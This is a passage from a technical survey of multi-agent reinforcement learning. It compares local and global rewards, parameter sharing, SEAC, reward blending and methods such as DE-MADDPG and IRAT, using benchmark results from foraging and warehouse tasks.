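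The fourth experiment avoids both problems. Radke and colleagues kept 30 agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and changed only how many of them shared rewards. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 5. Agents with no teammates learned to defect, which gives both agents 0. With one teammate each, they learned to cooperate with nearly everybody, although they met that teammate only 3% of the time. When all 30 shared one reward, the average reward was close to 2, the average for random choices.

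The last result is surprising because a reward shared by all 30 agents is perfectly aligned with cooperation. One agent's decision to cooperate raises the group's mean reward by 4/30, or about 0.13. If the other 29 choose at random, their decisions alone give that mean a standard deviation of about 0.36, so an agent can barely detect the effect of its own choice. Rewards arrive at every step in this game, so the difficulty came entirely from credit assignment.

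### Did an extra agent help in Level-Based Foraging?

Le and Ta base their suggestion on MAPPO's results with a global reward, which were poor on 15x15-3p-4f and good on 15x15-4p-3f. They say the extra agent made rewards less sparse, possibly because the agents shared parameters.

The second task has one more agent but also one fewer food, and Le and Ta don't separate the effects of these two changes. Their explanation is a reasonable conjecture, but their experiments don't test it because all their methods shared parameters.

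The benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison of three and four agents, with five foods on the same grid in both tasks. It also includes the task with four agents and three foods. All the agents trained on a global reward, and the table gives the mean score of five runs with its 95% interval.

| Algorithm | 3 agents, 5 foods | 4 agents, 5 foods | 4 agents, 3 foods |
|---|---|---|---|
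| IQL | 0.17 ± 0.08 | 0.22 ± 0.04 | 0.54 ± 0.18 |
| IA2C | 0.89 ± 0.04 | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| IPPO | 0.77 ± 0.08 | 0.67 ± 0.22 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| MADDPG | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
| COMA | 0.08 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.17 ± 0.04 |
| MAA2C | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| MAPPO | 0.77 ± 0.02 | 0.70 ± 0.25 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| VDN | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.13 |
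| QMIX | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |

(MADDPG and COMA are two more methods with centralised critics.)

With the number of food items fixed at five, adding a fourth agent raised the average score of seven of the nine algorithms. IPPO and MAPPO scored lower, but their intervals with four agents are so wide that both algorithms could have improved. Only VDN, QMIX and MAA2C improved enough that their intervals with three and four agents do not overlap.

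Adding an agent can raise the score even if the agents don't learn more. Four agents with the same skill as three would collect about a third more food within the time limit, as long as plenty of food was left. That would raise IQL's score from 0.17 to 0.23, and its actual score with four agents was 0.22. MADDPG and COMA also gained about as much as an extra agent of the same skill would add. VDN and QMIX gained much more, so the fourth agent probably helped them learn. Both still collected less than a third of the food.

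The benchmark's settings came from the task with three agents and five foods, so the comparison slightly favours that task. This may partly explain why IPPO and MAPPO did worse with a fourth agent.

With four agents, reducing the food from five items to three raised the score of every algorithm except QMIX. MAPPO gained 0.26 and IPPO 0.31, whereas the extra agent had not clearly helped either. With less food, the team has fewer items to find before the episode ends. The drop from four foods to three is therefore a good candidate explanation for MAPPO's recovery in Le and Ta's experiment, and there is no clear evidence in the benchmark that the extra agent was responsible.

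Le and Ta also attribute the better results of local rewards in the winner-takes-all tasks to adding a third agent. The grid grew from 8 by 8 or 10 by 10 to 15 by 15, which should have made the task harder, so the extra agent probably did help here.

But adding a third agent may have helped by changing the incentives. With two agents, the weaker one has no reason to take part in a joint load. With three, the middle agent wins the reward if it loads an item with the weakest one, provided their combined level is high enough, so two of the three agents can earn something from joint work. Each agent also has two possible partners instead of one. Running the standard reward rule with two and three agents on the same grid would show how much of the improvement came from easier searching.

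### Two or four robots in the warehouse

The benchmark also has a pair of tasks in the tiny RWARE warehouse, with two robots and with four. These are the actor-critic methods' deliveries per episode, for the whole team and for each robot:

| Algorithm | Team, 2 robots | Team, 4 robots | Per robot, 2 robots | Per robot, 4 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA2C | 8.2 | 26.3 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| MAA2C | 8.4 | 32.5 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
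| IPPO | 20.2 | 31.8 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| MAPPO | 21.2 | 49.4 | 10.6 | 12.4 |

Three of the four methods more than doubled the team's deliveries when the team grew from two robots to four, so deliveries per robot rose. IPPO's deliveries per robot fell, but its interval with four robots, about 5 to 11 per robot, includes the two-robot figure. The value-based methods made about one delivery or fewer with either team size.

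The number of requested shelves doubled along with the number of robots, so this result doesn't show that larger teams learn sparse tasks better. A robot that picks up a random shelf is twice as likely to have a requested one, and the whole team should make about four times as many deliveries by chance. In the rule of thumb, N and q both double, so learning from a global reward takes about as much experience as before, and learning from local rewards takes half as much.

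A fairer test compares two robots in the default version with four in the "hard" version, since both teams have two requests. MAPPO made 21.2 deliveries with two robots in the benchmark. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran four robots in the hard version for the same number of steps, and MAPPO averaged 17.1 deliveries.

If the comparison is fair, adding two robots made the team perform worse. The comparison may be unfair because the two studies differ in tuning and in how they score a run. A single study that ran both tasks with the same code would settle the question.

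Crowding is a likely reason for any loss. Robots carrying shelves must travel through narrow corridors, and Papoudakis and colleagues observe that two robots rarely get stuck there while four have to coordinate. The scores are consistent with this explanation. With two robots, MAPPO, which has a centralised critic, made 21.2 deliveries, and IPPO, which does not, made 20.2. With four, MAPPO made 49.4 and IPPO 31.8. A critic with information about every robot during training seems to matter more as the corridors fill up.

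### Larger teams with frequent rewards

In Star-Spread, Le and Ta's navigation task, a larger team adds noise without making rewards easier to find. N agents move among N landmarks on a circle. One agent, the hub, loses reward for the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent, so its reward drops when the team leaves any landmark uncovered. Each other agent loses reward only for its own distance to the closest landmark.

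The local rewards are not fully aligned, because two ordinary agents earn as much by standing on the same landmark as by covering two different ones, and only the hub's reward depends on which they do. The global reward still fell behind local rewards as N grew, so in the larger teams the noise that Le and Ta added evidently hurt performance more than the misalignment did.

Adding agents can't reduce sparsity in Star-Spread because every agent already receives a reward at every step. The number of landmarks also grows with the team. The result supports the warning about noise but doesn't show whether a larger team would find a rare reward sooner.

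The drone experiments by Li and Li come closer to separating the two effects, but they always used as many drones as tasks. On the 5 by 5 grid, going from 2 to 10 drones therefore also raised the share of points with a task from 8% to 40%. This made a random drone about five times as likely to earn a reward on any step, and success rates rose with both local and global rewards.

On the larger grids, where the shared reward collapsed, each drone's chance q of finding work stayed roughly constant while the team size N grew from 10 to 26. Each drone's input also grew, since it includes the position, last action and battery level of every drone. The drones with individual rewards had the same larger input and still learned, so input size alone can't explain the collapse.

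The two experiments fit the rule of thumb, even allowing for the tuning, which favoured individual rewards. Adding drones under a shared reward did no visible harm when there was also more work to find, but a shared reward stopped working when drones were added without more work.

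## Choosing whether agents share parameters

In a sparse task, parameter sharing determines how many agents learn from each rare success. Le and Ta conjecture that an extra agent made a foraging task easier under a global reward, possibly because the agents shared parameters. Extending the two-action example to a shared network shows that pooling experience alone can't explain this.

### What one success changes

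Let θ be the single set of parameters that all N agents use. Agent k's score s_k still points towards making its chosen action more likely, but all the scores now act on the same network, so each update adds them up. With local rewards, the update is

s_1 G_1 + s_2 G_2 + ... + s_N G_N

With a global reward, it is

(s_1 + s_2 + ... + s_N) × (G_1 + G_2 + ... + G_N)

Multiplying out the global version gives N² products. The local version consists of the N products that pair an agent's action with its own reward. The other N(N − 1) are cross terms.

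Suppose four robots share one network, and one delivers a shelf while the other three turn around in empty corridors. With local rewards, the network becomes more likely to repeat the delivering robot's action, which benefits all four robots. With a global reward, the network also becomes more likely to repeat the three turns. If each robot had its own network, the other three would learn nothing from the delivery under local rewards, and would learn only to repeat their turns under a global reward.

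Sharing parameters doesn't make a local reward better aligned, because the local update still leaves out the cross terms. Le and Ta's agents shared parameters in every run, but with local rewards they failed on both two-agent tasks where the stronger agent took everything.

### The two-action example with one network

In the sparse two-action example, four separate learners needed 98 episodes with local rewards and 395 with a global reward before the signal was as large as the noise. Now suppose all four share the same parameters θ and the algorithm still subtracts the mean reward.

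| Step | Shared network, local rewards | Shared network, global reward |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 4 × 0.005 = 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Variance of the update | 4 × 0.00245 = 0.0098 | 0.0398 |
| Divided by the squared signal (0.0004) | 25 episodes | 100 episodes |

The global update contains 16 products of a score and a reward. Each contributes 0.002475 to the variance, which makes 0.0396, and small overlaps between the products add the remaining 0.0002. The four combinations of reward and network then compare as follows:

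| Episodes needed, four agents | Local rewards | Global reward |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 98 | 395 |
| One shared network | 25 | 100 |

Sharing parameters cuts the number of episodes needed for learning to a quarter under either reward, and replacing local rewards with a global one quadruples it, with or without sharing. A team that shares parameters and trains on a global reward therefore learns about as fast as agents with separate parameters and local rewards.

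Four agents acting at random succeed about four times in total over 100 episodes. With local rewards, a shared network gets four useful updates from these successes and no others. With a global reward, each success also produces a random update from each of the other three agents, so the network gets 4 useful updates and 12 random ones. A separate learner on a global reward gets the same mixture, but only after 395 episodes.

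For a team of N agents, the shared network needs about 98/N episodes with local rewards and 100 − 2/N with a global reward:

| Team size | Separate, local | Separate, global | Shared, local | Shared, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 197 | 49 | 99 |
| 3 | 98 | 296 | 33 | 99 |
| 4 | 98 | 395 | 25 | 100 |
| 8 | 98 | 791 | 12 | 100 |

When agents share a network, adding one helps learning a great deal under local rewards. Under a global reward, the extra agent adds as much noise as signal, so the number of episodes needed to learn hardly changes. Le and Ta's explanation would require sharing to make the task easier, but under a global reward it only keeps a larger team from learning more slowly.

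A wrong update also affects more agents when they share a network. After 25 episodes with a global reward, the signal is half the size of the noise, and the update has about a 31% chance of favouring the wrong action. Separate learners make such mistakes independently, so some of the team usually improves, whereas a wrong update to a shared network makes all four agents worse.

### What the example leaves out

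Suppose that, instead of each agent earning its own reward as in the example, the team always receives 1 when all four agents choose correctly and 0 otherwise. Without a baseline, separate learners need 15 episodes. With one shared network, the update is 4 × 1/2 = 2 in the one episode out of 16 that succeeds, and 0 in the rest. Its mean is 1/8 and its variance is 15/64, so the shared network also needs 15 episodes. Sharing doesn't reduce the number of episodes because no agent has a success that the others missed.

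Pooling also assumes that every agent should do the same thing. If two of the four agents need the other action, the useful parts of their updates cancel exactly, and the network learns nothing from either reward. Giving the network each agent's number as an input lets it treat the agents differently. If it kept the agents completely separate, it would be equivalent to four separate learners and would again need 98 or 395 episodes. A real network with agent numbers falls somewhere between full pooling and separate learners.

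Even interchangeable agents sometimes have to act differently. Suppose two agents see the same thing and must cover two landmarks, A and B. If they share a network that isn't given agent numbers, each goes to A with the same probability p, and together they cover both landmarks with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. Four agents with four landmarks would succeed at most about 9% of the time. Agents with separate networks could succeed every time. The limit is less severe in most tasks, because agents in different places see different things and a shared network can therefore choose different actions for them.

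### Sharing under a global reward

Papoudakis and colleagues ran their nine algorithms both with and without parameter sharing, always on a global reward. The shared network received the agent's number as a list of zeros with a 1 in that agent's position. These are the deliveries per episode in the warehouse, with separate networks first and a shared network second:

| Algorithm | Tiny, 2 robots | Tiny, 4 robots | Small, 4 robots |
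|---|---|---|---|
| IA2C | 5.6 / 8.2 | 18.0 / 26.3 | 3.1 / 6.5 |
| MAA2C | 6.2 / 8.4 | 31.6 / 32.5 | 5.0 / 10.3 |
| IPPO | 8.7 / 20.2 | 14.1 / 31.8 | 5.8 / 19.8 |
| MAPPO | 17.5 / 21.2 | 38.7 / 49.4 | 13.8 / 27.0 |

Sharing parameters helped in every case, and with four robots it helped all four methods more in the small warehouse, where rewards are rarer, than in the tiny one. Compared with separate networks, sharing multiplied MAPPO's deliveries by 1.28 in the tiny warehouse and 1.96 in the small one, and IPPO's by 2.3 and 3.4. Papoudakis and colleagues conclude that the gain from sharing seems to grow as rewards become sparser, because a shared network trains on more trajectories.

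They count both larger grids and smaller teams as sparser. The warehouse results support this for grid size but not for team size. In the tiny warehouse, sharing improved IA2C, IPPO and MAPPO by about the same proportion with two robots as with four.

The foraging scores fit the same pattern. The table averages the four actor-critic methods:

| Task | Separate networks | Shared network |
|---|---|---|
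| 10x10-3p-3f | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 15x15-4p-3f | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 15x15-4p-5f | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 15x15-3p-5f | 0.64 | 0.83 |

The scale explains part of this pattern, because a team that already scores 0.98 has little room to improve. The warehouse scores are not close to a maximum, so they are better evidence that sparsity matters.

The pattern also doesn't hold when a learner finds almost no rewards, because pooling the experience of several agents doesn't help when none of them has succeeded. On 10x10-3p-3f, sharing parameters raised IQL from 0.54 to 0.93 and QMIX from 0.22 to 0.84. But on 15x15-3p-5f, IQL rose only from 0.11 to 0.17 and QMIX from 0.06 to 0.09, and in the warehouse both stayed below one delivery with or without sharing.

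These results also test Le and Ta's conjecture. The benchmark's closest match to their pair of tasks is 15x15-3p-5f and 15x15-4p-3f. With separate networks, MAPPO scored 0.49 on the first and 0.89 on the second, and IPPO scored 0.62 and 0.90, so the second task was easier even without parameter sharing.

With the food held at five items, adding a fourth agent changed the actor-critic average little, from 0.64 to 0.67 with separate networks and from 0.83 to 0.81 with a shared network. In value decomposition methods, however, an extra agent may help a shared network. VDN rose from 0.15 to 0.30 with a shared network but only from 0.11 to 0.14 with separate ones, and QMIX followed the same pattern.

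Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, reran the benchmark's foraging and warehouse tasks for five of the algorithms, with ten runs of each instead of five. Sharing parameters again gave better results. They also measured each agent's contribution by copying the environment once per agent at every test step, making that agent stand still in its copy, and recording how much the team reward fell.

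On 10x10-3p-3f, the three agents contributed about equally when they shared parameters. With separate networks, some agents contributed much more than others, especially under IQL and VDN. This looks like the lazy agent problem, and sharing would reduce it because an agent that has fallen behind gets the network its teammates improved. But the measurement comes from a single run of each method, and agents that hadn't learned yet would produce the same imbalance.

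### Sharing under local rewards

Christianos and colleagues tested parameter sharing with local rewards and got a different result. They compared separate actor-critic learners, a single network shared by all agents, and their own method, Shared Experience Actor-Critic (SEAC). In SEAC, each agent keeps its own network but also trains on its teammates' experience.

Agent i minimises the usual actor-critic loss on its own action, plus one extra term for each teammate k:

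−λ × w_k × log π_i(a_k | o_k) × δ_k

Here a_k is the action that teammate k took after observation o_k, and π_i(a_k | o_k) is the probability that agent i would have taken it. The error δ_k = r_k + γV_i(o_k') − V_i(o_k) uses the teammate's reward and agent i's own critic. If the teammate's action was better than agent i's critic predicted, agent i becomes more likely to take it after the same observation.

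The weight w_k = π_i(a_k | o_k) / π_k(a_k | o_k) corrects for the difference between agent i's policy and the policy of teammate k, which chose the action. If the teammate loads food with probability 0.5 and agent i would do so with probability 0.25, the experience counts half as much. In practice most weights stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, so the agents learned similar but not identical policies. The constant λ sets how much the teammates' experience counts. Christianos and colleagues used λ = 1 and found that the results changed little unless λ was close to 0, where SEAC is almost the same as separate learning.

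SEAC pairs each teammate's reward with that teammate's own action, so it adds no cross terms. If a global reward replaced r_k, the extra terms would also contain the bystander noise. At the start of the two-action example, all the policies are the same and every weight is 1, so SEAC needs as many episodes as a shared network, which is 25 with local rewards and 100 with a global reward.

The derivation assumes that swapping two agents' positions also swaps their rewards, and that each agent treats its reward as depending only on its own action. The swap assumption fits warehouse robots well. The second assumption is weaker in foraging, where collecting some food takes two agents.

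The scores below are means over five runs, with standard deviations:

| Task | Separate networks | One shared network | SEAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, 10 by 11, 4 robots | 40.1 ± 5.6 | 36.8 ± 2.4 | 45.1 ± 2.9 |
| Warehouse, 10 by 20, 4 robots | 13.8 ± 1.3 | 9.5 ± 0.8 | 24.0 ± 1.9 |
| LBF 15x15-3p-4f | 0.13 ± 0.04 | 0.18 ± 0.08 | 0.43 ± 0.09 |
| LBF 8x8-2p-2f-coop | 0.37 ± 0.10 | 0.38 ± 0.10 | 0.64 ± 0.08 |

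In the larger warehouse, one shared network did worse than separate networks, and SEAC did much better than either. SEAC's scores began rising after roughly 1/N of the steps that separate learners needed, consistent with the two-action example for pooled experience with local rewards. The shared network learned about as quickly as SEAC at first but then levelled off, which Christianos and colleagues attribute to the robots' identical policies limiting how well they can coordinate. SEAC took at most 4% more computing time than separate learning.

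In the sparse pursuit task, SEAC learned to catch the prey, while one shared network did as badly as separate learners. Pooling alone helps little with joint rewards, so SEAC's advantage there probably has another source. One possibility is that its networks start from different random weights, so the agents explore in more varied ways.

### Why the two studies disagree

Adding the benchmark's separate-network scores and the shared-network scores from Christianos and colleagues to the earlier warehouse comparison fills all four combinations of reward and network:

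| Warehouse and network | Local rewards | Global reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny, separate | 40.1 | 18.0 |
| Tiny, shared | 36.8 | 26.3 |
| Small, separate | 13.8 | 3.1 |
| Small, shared | 9.5 | 6.5 |

Local rewards did better in every row. With separate networks, agents with local rewards made 2.2 times as many deliveries in the tiny warehouse and 4.4 times as many in the small one. With a shared network, the ratios were about 1.4 and 1.5. The studies' main results use different kinds of network, so comparing only those results (40.1 with 26.3 and 13.8 with 6.5) understates how much worse separate learners do with a global reward. All the ratios are rough, as in the earlier comparison.

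The studies probably disagree about sharing partly because the benchmark's shared network received each agent's number as input, while the one used by Christianos and colleagues did not. Robots with identical policies are likely to block each other in narrow corridors, and agent numbers would let them learn different behaviors. Neither study tested its shared network both with and without agent numbers, so this remains an inference.

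The length of training may matter as much. Separate learners on a global reward are the slowest of the four combinations, so the faster start from sharing parameters helps them most. Separate learners on local rewards learn sooner, and by the end of training any limit on how well the shared policy can coordinate is more likely to show. The benchmark's scores are consistent with this. In the small warehouse, IA2C with a shared network averaged 2.45 over training, 37% of its best score of 6.54. A score that rose in a straight line throughout training would average half of its final value, so IA2C was probably still improving when training ended.

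Tuning could have added to the difference. Christianos and colleagues tuned settings in the warehouse with only the separate learners, then reused them for the shared network and SEAC. The algorithm is a less likely cause, because sharing helped all four actor-critic methods in the benchmark.

Sharing parameters can still help when agents receive local rewards. Li, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained actor-critic agents on individual rewards. In Level-Based Foraging, shared networks beat separate ones, whether or not they received each agent's number as input. In a warehouse where robots had to deliver shelves of different colours, the shared network without agent numbers did worse than the other methods, which performed about equally.

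For interchangeable agents in a sparse task, the evidence favours starting with a shared network that takes each agent's number as an input. If the agents have aligned local rewards and their scores level off early, SEAC is a good next step.

### Agents that need different roles

Parameter sharing fails most clearly when two agents that see the same thing need to act differently. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) isolates this problem with a task in which each agent must move to the landmark of its own colour but can't see any agent's colour. The rewards are frequent, so separate networks learn the task easily. A shared network without agent numbers has no input that identifies the right landmark for each agent.

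A shared network that receives each agent's number has all the information it needs, yet its performance fell sharply with as few as three colours. Enlarging the network in proportion to the number of colours didn't fix this. The experiments also showed that agents interfere with each other, because an update for one agent's goal erases what another agent needs.

Having different kinds of agent doesn't always cause this conflict. The StarCraft task MMM2 has seven marines, two marauders and a medivac that heals the others. In the benchmark, MAPPO scored 17.8 with a shared network and 10.0 with separate ones, while QMIX scored 18.4 and 12.3 respectively. All ten units work towards the same reward, and the seven marines can learn from each other.

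*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found no clear benefit from parameter sharing across all its tasks. Sharing helped in a traffic task, where the agents have similar observations and goals, and was less effective in tasks where agents have specialised roles, such as controlling parts of a robot hand.

Giving each agent an identifying number is the simplest remedy but doesn't always work. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that these numbers improved results in StarCraft battles with five and eight marines. In the 27-marine battle and in MMM2, they slowed training and didn't improve results. The paper's method gives each agent a different random part of one network, and it did better in all four battles.

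Another remedy is to share parameters only among similar agents. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues call their version selective parameter sharing. Before training, the agents act at random, and a model learns to predict each agent's next observation and reward from its current observation, its action and a short code for that agent. The code can hold only information specific to that agent, such as how its actions work or what earns it a reward. A clustering algorithm then groups agents with similar codes, and the agents in each group train one shared network. They tested the method with up to 200 agents.

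This method is weak in sparse tasks when agents differ only in what earns them a reward. Random play must produce some rewards before the codes can distinguish the agents, and in the warehouse it rarely does. A global reward also hides the difference, because every agent receives the same reward. The method is safer when the agents also differ in their observations or actions, as the robots do in the coloured warehouse.

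Giving each of the K groups its own network leaves each network with less data to learn from, and Li and colleagues attribute slow learning in foraging to this. Their adaptive version clusters the agents in the same way but keeps one network and switches off a different set of its neurons for each group. It did best in foraging and about as well as one network per agent in the coloured-landmark task. With 30 agents of three types, one network per agent needed 30 times as many parameters as the adaptive version, and one network per group needed three times as many.

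*HyperMARL* (2024) trains a network that generates the weights of each agent's policy from a code that identifies the agent. Its gradient averages each agent's own data before applying the part that depends on the agent's identity. This reduces the interference that arises when a single network mixes noisy observations with agent IDs. The method can't remove teammates' rewards from a global reward, so the cross-term noise remains.

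Whether sharing parameters works can also depend on the training algorithm. HAPPO updates agents one at a time, so each update to a shared network also changes the policies of agents it has already updated. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) found that HAPPO was unstable with shared parameters and failed to converge in some MMM2 runs, while a sequential method with lower-variance updates was stable.

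Sharing parameters can cause other problems. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that cooperative and defecting behaviours became increasingly entangled inside a shared network, and it considers sharing only within groups as one option. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) found that one agent can dominate the updates to shared parameters in teams of language models.

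### The missing experiment

The studies so far changed either the reward or the network, but none ran all four combinations of local or global rewards and shared or separate parameters with the same code and tasks. They therefore can't show how much the benefit of sharing parameters depends on the reward.

A good test would train IPPO in the small warehouse with teams of two, four and eight robots and a fixed number of requested shelves, such as four. For each team size, it would compare separate networks, a shared network that takes agent numbers as input and a shared network that doesn't, each trained on local and on global rewards. With 20 runs of each combination, that makes 360 runs.

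At 40 million steps per run, simulating the warehouse would take roughly 3,700 hours on a single processor core. Tuning and network training would add to that, but the original benchmark used about 139,000 processor hours in total.

The experiment should record both the steps needed to reach a fixed number of deliveries and the final score, because a shared network can learn faster and still finish lower. If the two-action example is a good guide, a larger team will reach the target sooner only with a shared network and local rewards, and will take longer with separate networks and a global reward. Crowded corridors will slow every version, so the combinations should be compared at the same team size.

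If larger teams with a shared network also learned faster under a global reward, the extra robots would be helping in some way other than pooling experience. If the shared network did worse than separate ones only when it wasn't given each agent's number, identical policies would probably explain its poor result in the SEAC experiments. Repeating the test in Level-Based Foraging, with some food that takes two agents to collect, would show whether extra partners change the result.

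## Combining local and global rewards

A designer can also train agents on both local and global rewards. Which method fits depends mostly on what information the task provides. Some tasks supply both rewards, and in others the designer can work out which agents can influence each other. The hardest case is a task that provides only a single reward for the whole team.

### A weighted blend

The simplest method trains agent i on

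(1 − τ) × r_i + τ × (mean of all the agents' local rewards)

where τ runs from 0 (purely local) to 1 (purely global). In the foraging example, A earned 1/6, B earned 1/3 and C earned nothing, so the mean is 1/6. With τ = 1/2, A receives 1/6, B receives 1/4 and C receives 1/12. The three still add up to 1/2, because the formula uses the mean and not the sum.

Blending local and global rewards can fix a misaligned reward. In the two-agent example, under the rule that gives the stronger agent everything, the weaker agent's blended reward when its partner chooses joint work is 2τ for joining in and 1 − τ/2 for working alone. Joining gives the higher reward once τ is above 0.4, and joint work becomes an equilibrium. But an untrained partner chooses joint work only about half the time, so the weaker agent needs τ above 2/3 before it has a reason to start joining in.

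The blend also brings back some of the noise of a global reward. The table repeats the calculation for four separate learners with sparse rewards and shows the weight each agent puts on one teammate's reward relative to its own.

| τ | Episodes before the signal matches the noise | Weight on a teammate's reward, relative to own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 0.20 |
| 2/3 | 131 | 0.33 |
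| 0.8 | 172 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 395 | 1 |

The extra noise grows with the square of the weight on teammates' rewards, so a moderate blend adds little noise. Learning with τ set to 2/3 takes a third more episodes than with local rewards, while a fully global reward takes four times as many as local rewards.

A moderate blend doesn't remove every bad incentive. If an action raises an agent's own return by 1 and lowers its three teammates' combined return by 3, the agent will still learn it at τ = 0.5, because it counts their loss as only 0.6. The same τ also gives each teammate's reward less weight in a larger team. At τ = 2/3, a teammate's reward has 1/3 the weight of the agent's own in a team of four, but only 1/6 in a team of ten, so τ may need to increase as the team grows.

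Urgun and Gungor's tests of a repaired Overcooked reward give some direct evidence for blending. The repaired reward splits the onion bonus between cook and supplier exactly as the formula does at τ = 0.5. When the cook kept the whole bonus, the chefs made almost no soup.

OpenAI's Dota 2 system used the same formula for its five heroes and called τ "team spirit". OpenAI started with a low value to reduce the noise while each hero learned basic skills, then raised it towards 1 during training so that the heroes would play for the team.

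Moving from local to global rewards is risky, as the two-agent example also shows. Even with a fully global reward, an agent learns to choose joint work only if its partner already chooses it more than a quarter of the time. If both agents have thoroughly learned to work alone by the time τ rises, they will keep doing so. When selfish habits are easy to learn in a task, it is safer to start with τ well above 0.

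### Separate critics for the two rewards

In LBF and RWARE, the local rewards add up to the team reward. In other tasks, the local reward reflects a separate goal or is a bonus the designer adds to guide learning, and the team return counts only the team reward.

Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, studied a case of the first type. Four bodyguards protect a VIP among ten bystanders. The global reward depends on how well their formation shields the VIP, and the local reward is −1 whenever a bodyguard is too close to the VIP or too far away. An earlier version of the task combined the two rewards with a fixed weight. Sheikh and Bölöni argue that this makes the policy swing between the two goals, especially when one reward is sparse and the other dense, and that finding a good weight for each scenario takes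 many slow training runs.

DE-MADDPG uses separate critics for the global and local rewards. All the agents share one global critic, which takes every agent's observation and action as input and learns to predict the global reward. Each agent also has a local critic, which predicts that agent's local reward from only its own observation and action. Each policy outputs an action directly, and training adjusts that action in the direction that raises the sum of the two critics' values.

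These are the average global returns in four simulated scenarios, where closer to zero is better. The last column includes two general improvements to the learner, which correct critics' overestimates and replay surprising experiences more often.

| Scenario | MADDPG | Two critics | Two critics with both improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall | −7.59 | −6.27 | −4.87 |
| Random landmarks | −7.67 | −6.34 | −4.43 |
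| Street | −3.43 | −2.66 | −2.13 |
| Pie in the face | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The second critic accounted for roughly half of the total gain in the first three scenarios, and it helped the local goal more than the global one. In the shopping mall, the bodyguards' local return was −1.44 with MADDPG and −0.30 with two critics. Keeping a set distance from someone is an easy task with a dense reward, but MADDPG did badly even at that when the bodyguards had to pursue both goals.

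The method still weights the local reward against the global one, although Sheikh and Bölöni count the absence of a blending weight as an advantage. Adding the two directions is the same as following the gradient of the summed returns, so the scale of the rewards sets the weight. If a designer divides the global reward by ten, the bodyguards will attend mostly to their distance. The method does change what each critic has to learn, and two simple predictions can be easier to learn than one mixed one.

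The experiment provides little evidence about rare rewards. Episodes last at most 25 steps, so a return of −7.59 means an average penalty of about 0.3 per step.

### Two policies for each agent

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, supplement a sparse team reward with dense individual rewards to guide the agents. Summing the two changes the agents' objective. For example, a football team that is rewarded too much for passing and tackling may get better at both and stop trying to win.

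IRAT gives each agent two policies. The individual policy learns from the dense individual reward and plays all the training games. The team policy learns from those games using the sparse team reward, and the agent acts on it after training. Because the team policy learns from actions the individual policy chose, IRAT weights each action to correct for the mismatch, much as SEAC does.

A penalty keeps the two policies close, and its strength changes during training:

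1. Early on, the penalty pulls the team policy towards the individual policy, so the team policy picks up basic skills before it has seen many team rewards.
2. Later, that pull fades and a second one grows, which draws the individual policy towards the team policy. The agents then explore in places where the team has earned rewards.
3. Throughout, the individual policy takes larger steps when an update brings it closer to the team policy, and smaller ones when an update would move it away.

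Wang and colleagues tested this in three small simulated tasks. Each has a different relationship between the two rewards.

| Task | Dense individual reward | Sparse team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, 5 agents | for being near prey, plus 5 for a hit | 20 when at least two agents hit the same prey |
| Spread, 4 agents | for being near a landmark that the team hasn't found | 10 for each landmark that at least two agents reach together |
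| Attack, 3 agents | for being near the target, minus a penalty for collisions | 20 when all three reach the target together |

In predator-prey the individual reward is useful because agents that chase prey sometimes hit it together. Agents trained on the team reward alone hardly learned anything. Agents trained on the individual reward alone did fairly well, better than agents trained on the sum of the two. IRAT did best.

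In the spread task, the individual reward is misleading because finding one landmark brings a sudden penalty, as each agent's reward starts to depend on its distance to the other landmark. Agents trained with the other methods learned to hold back and found at most one landmark. IRAT's agents earned a higher team reward while their individual reward fell.

In the attack task, three agents can't reach the target together without colliding, because it is a fifth of the size of an agent. Agents trained on individual rewards alone succeeded less often as training went on, because they got better at avoiding each other. IRAT scored far higher than every other method.

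The largest test was a five-a-side football game on half a pitch, in which the team earned a reward of 1 for a goal and nothing otherwise. Individual rewards covered shots, passes, possession and position. IRAT reached six goals per game within 5 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. Agents trained only on the team reward caught up with IRAT near the end, at 50 million steps. Agents trained on a mixture of team and individual rewards improved quickly at first but finished below both.

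In that game, the individual rewards saved time without improving the final result, and mixing them into the team reward made the result worse. The designers rewarded good passes, but no method learned a passing game. The players dribbled into the box and shot, which was enough to beat the built-in opponent.

IRAT is supported by experiments but not by a theorem. It replaces the blending weight with two penalty schedules, which also need choosing. The individual reward must also lead the team to at least a few successes, because the team policy learns only from games that the individual policy played. When Wang and colleagues removed the pull towards the team policy, the results gradually fell back to those of individual rewards alone.

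### Local rewards inside value decomposition

Value decomposition methods such as QMIX normally need a global reward. In *Locality Matters*, Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz (2021) adapt these methods to use local rewards while still maximising the team's total reward.

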